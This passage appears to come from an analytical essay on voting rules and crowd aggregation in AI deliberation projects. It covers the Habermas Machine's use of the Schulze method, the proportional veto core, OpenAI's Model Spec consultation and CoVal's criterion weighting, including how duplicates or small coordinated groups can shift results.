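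A survey company recruited the participants, so outsiders couldn't easily join. A coordinated minority among the participants would have found it easier to block a statement than to get one adopted. If 90% of both groups support a statement, it scores 0.81. A bloc making up 11% of the smaller group, or about 4% of all participants, could push it below the cut-off by voting against it. The same bloc would have to win over at least 72% of each group to get its own statement adopted.

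### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements for small groups to endorse. The topics were questions of UK policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. For each question, the procedure had four steps:

1. Each member of a group privately wrote a short opinion.
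2. A language model drafted 16 statements from these opinions, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked one. Repeating this produced four statements.
3. The members ranked the four statements, and the same rule picked a winner.
4. The members criticised the winner, the system wrote revised statements, and the members ranked those.

Tessler and colleagues identify the system's voting rule by its independence of clones. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) and *Independence of Approximate Clones* both call it the Schulze method. The system therefore relies on the voting rule, rather than moderators, to handle duplicates. The winning statements went back to the groups, and judgments from earlier rounds helped train the system.

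Schulze withstands exact clones but not always near-clones. In his reanalysis of 2,581 of these groups' rankings under four other rules, Delemazure also looked at losing statements of any kind. Removing one could change the winner in 5% of groups under Ranked Pairs, 10% under instant-runoff voting, 22% under Borda and 26% under plurality. He expects Ranked Pairs to behave much like Schulze.

In a group of five, any three members who rank the same statement first can make it win under the Schulze method. Members can also affect the statements through what they write. Tessler and colleagues estimated that minority opinions, which made up 29% of opinions on average, had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. The extra weight helps people who sincerely disagree, but it could also reward someone who exaggerates their objections. The researchers say participants must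 be willing to contribute in good faith.

The researchers measured agreement by asking people for their views on each question before and after the discussion. The gap between the shares of people on either side of a question grew by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, unanimity rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups who only read and rated each other's opinions showed no such change. Some of the convergence was towards the side that was already larger. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%.

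### When copies should count

Chooi and colleagues argue that Schulze is the wrong rule for finding common ground because it lets a slim majority override everyone else. Suppose a language model writes 99 neutral statements, which voters find interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If 51% prefer the insulting statement, it wins under Schulze. They think independence of clones makes this worse, because the 99 neutral statements count no more than one would.

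Borda wouldn't help. The insulting statement would win 51% of its comparisons, while the neutral ones would win about half of theirs.

They propose choosing from the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. Take any coalition of participants and the set of options that all its members prefer to some option $a$. The coalition can block $a$ if

$$\text{coalition's share of participants} + \text{set's share of options} > 1$$

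The core contains every option that no coalition can block. In the example, 49% of participants prefer 99% of the statements to the insulting one. These shares add up to 148%, so those participants can block it.

On the previous section's ballots with X and M, X wins under Borda and every Condorcet method, but the 40% who rank it last can block it because they prefer the other four options, which are 80% of the list. No group can block M, which everyone ranks third, or A, which 60% rank second and 40% rank fourth.

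Under this approach, the number of similar statements is meant to affect the result, because it indicates which views are mainstream. But that gives power to whoever decides how to generate the statements. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that participants must find the source of the statements broadly acceptable.

In a comparison of rules on preferences that ChatGPT simulated for people with different backgrounds, Schulze and plurality could pick statements far outside the core, so the objection applies beyond contrived examples. But the simulation doesn't show how often this happened in the Habermas Machine's real groups.

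### OpenAI's consultation on the Model Spec

OpenAI's 2025 consultation also used rankings, but OpenAI published no formula connecting them to the changes it made. For each prompt, OpenAI generated three answers to represent different opinions and added one from its GPT-4o model. This made near-copies less likely than if all four answers had come from the same instructions.

A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by how well they followed the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed with it most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

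OpenAI used two methods to turn these gaps into proposals:

- A reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the model's rankings closer to people's.
- A researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them.

OpenAI's staff then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. The report doesn't specify how OpenAI combined participants' rankings, or whether it produced a single ranking for each prompt, so we can't calculate whether adding a similar answer would have changed a proposal. Adding one could have done so if OpenAI averaged the answers' positions, as it did in a later study.

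The direct result was a change to a document rather than a newly trained model. The change may affect later models, since OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports testing how well models follow the Spec.

About 17 people judged each prompt, so five people coordinating their answers would have given about 30% of the responses to it. One version of the automated method examined one conversation at a time, which would have made it easier for a small group to influence a proposal. But the participants were recruited, and OpenAI's staff had the final say. The staff's review limits the influence of both organised groups and the public as a whole.

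An average of 80% could mean that everyone agreed with the model 80% of the time, or that three quarters of people agreed 90% of the time and the rest only 50%. OpenAI released the data, including each person's full ranking of four answers, so researchers can calculate rank variance and divisiveness. Ouaguenouni and colleagues showed that these can't be calculated from pairwise totals. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

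### Criteria written by the crowd

CoVal, which OpenAI published in January 2026, uses the criteria that participants rated in the same consultation. For each prompt, participants rated six criteria for a good answer and could add their own. Only the person who wrote an added criterion rated it. After Hitzig and colleagues removed unusable entries, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 prompts.

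They released the criteria in a full version and a shorter one. In the full version, an answer's score is the sum of contributions from the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible total. If $n$ people gave a criterion an average rating of $\bar x$, it contributes

$$\bar x\, n^{1/4}$$

Under this formula, duplicate criteria can greatly increase the total contribution. If 16 people rate one criterion at 8, it contributes 8 × 2 = 16. If the same 16 people each write their own version and rate it at 8, those versions contribute 16 × 8 = 128.

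A small group could exploit this without rating anything dishonestly. If three people each added a version of the same criterion and rated it at 10, their versions would together contribute 30, nearly twice as much as the criterion that 16 people rated at 8. Other participants couldn't vote these additions down because they never saw them.

The shorter version usually has four criteria per prompt, so copies could crowd out other ideas. To prevent this, Hitzig and colleagues used language models and human reviewers to merge criteria with the same meaning, then picked the highest-rated ones that didn't conflict. They say they adjusted the ratings when merging but don't say how, so we can't work out how much weight an idea gained from several people writing it.

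Leaving out conflicting criteria also hides disagreement. For a prompt about polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version has some criteria against moral or religious commentary and others in favor of relevant Islamic context. The shorter version includes neither. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

The follow-up study tested the scores on 140 of the prompts. Its 982 participants ranked three answers to each prompt they saw: the crowd's favourite from the first study, a rewrite guided by the criteria, and a rewrite that aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of pairs, but matched individual choices only a little over 60% of the time. The crowd's ranking is easier to match because averaging cancels out many of the differences between people, so a high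 match with it is weak evidence that people agree with one another.

The three answers to each prompt were also closely related. With answers ranked by average position, removing one rewrite could have reversed the order of the other two. That would have affected only the reported accuracy of the scores, because Hitzig and colleagues used the rankings to check the scores, not to train a model.
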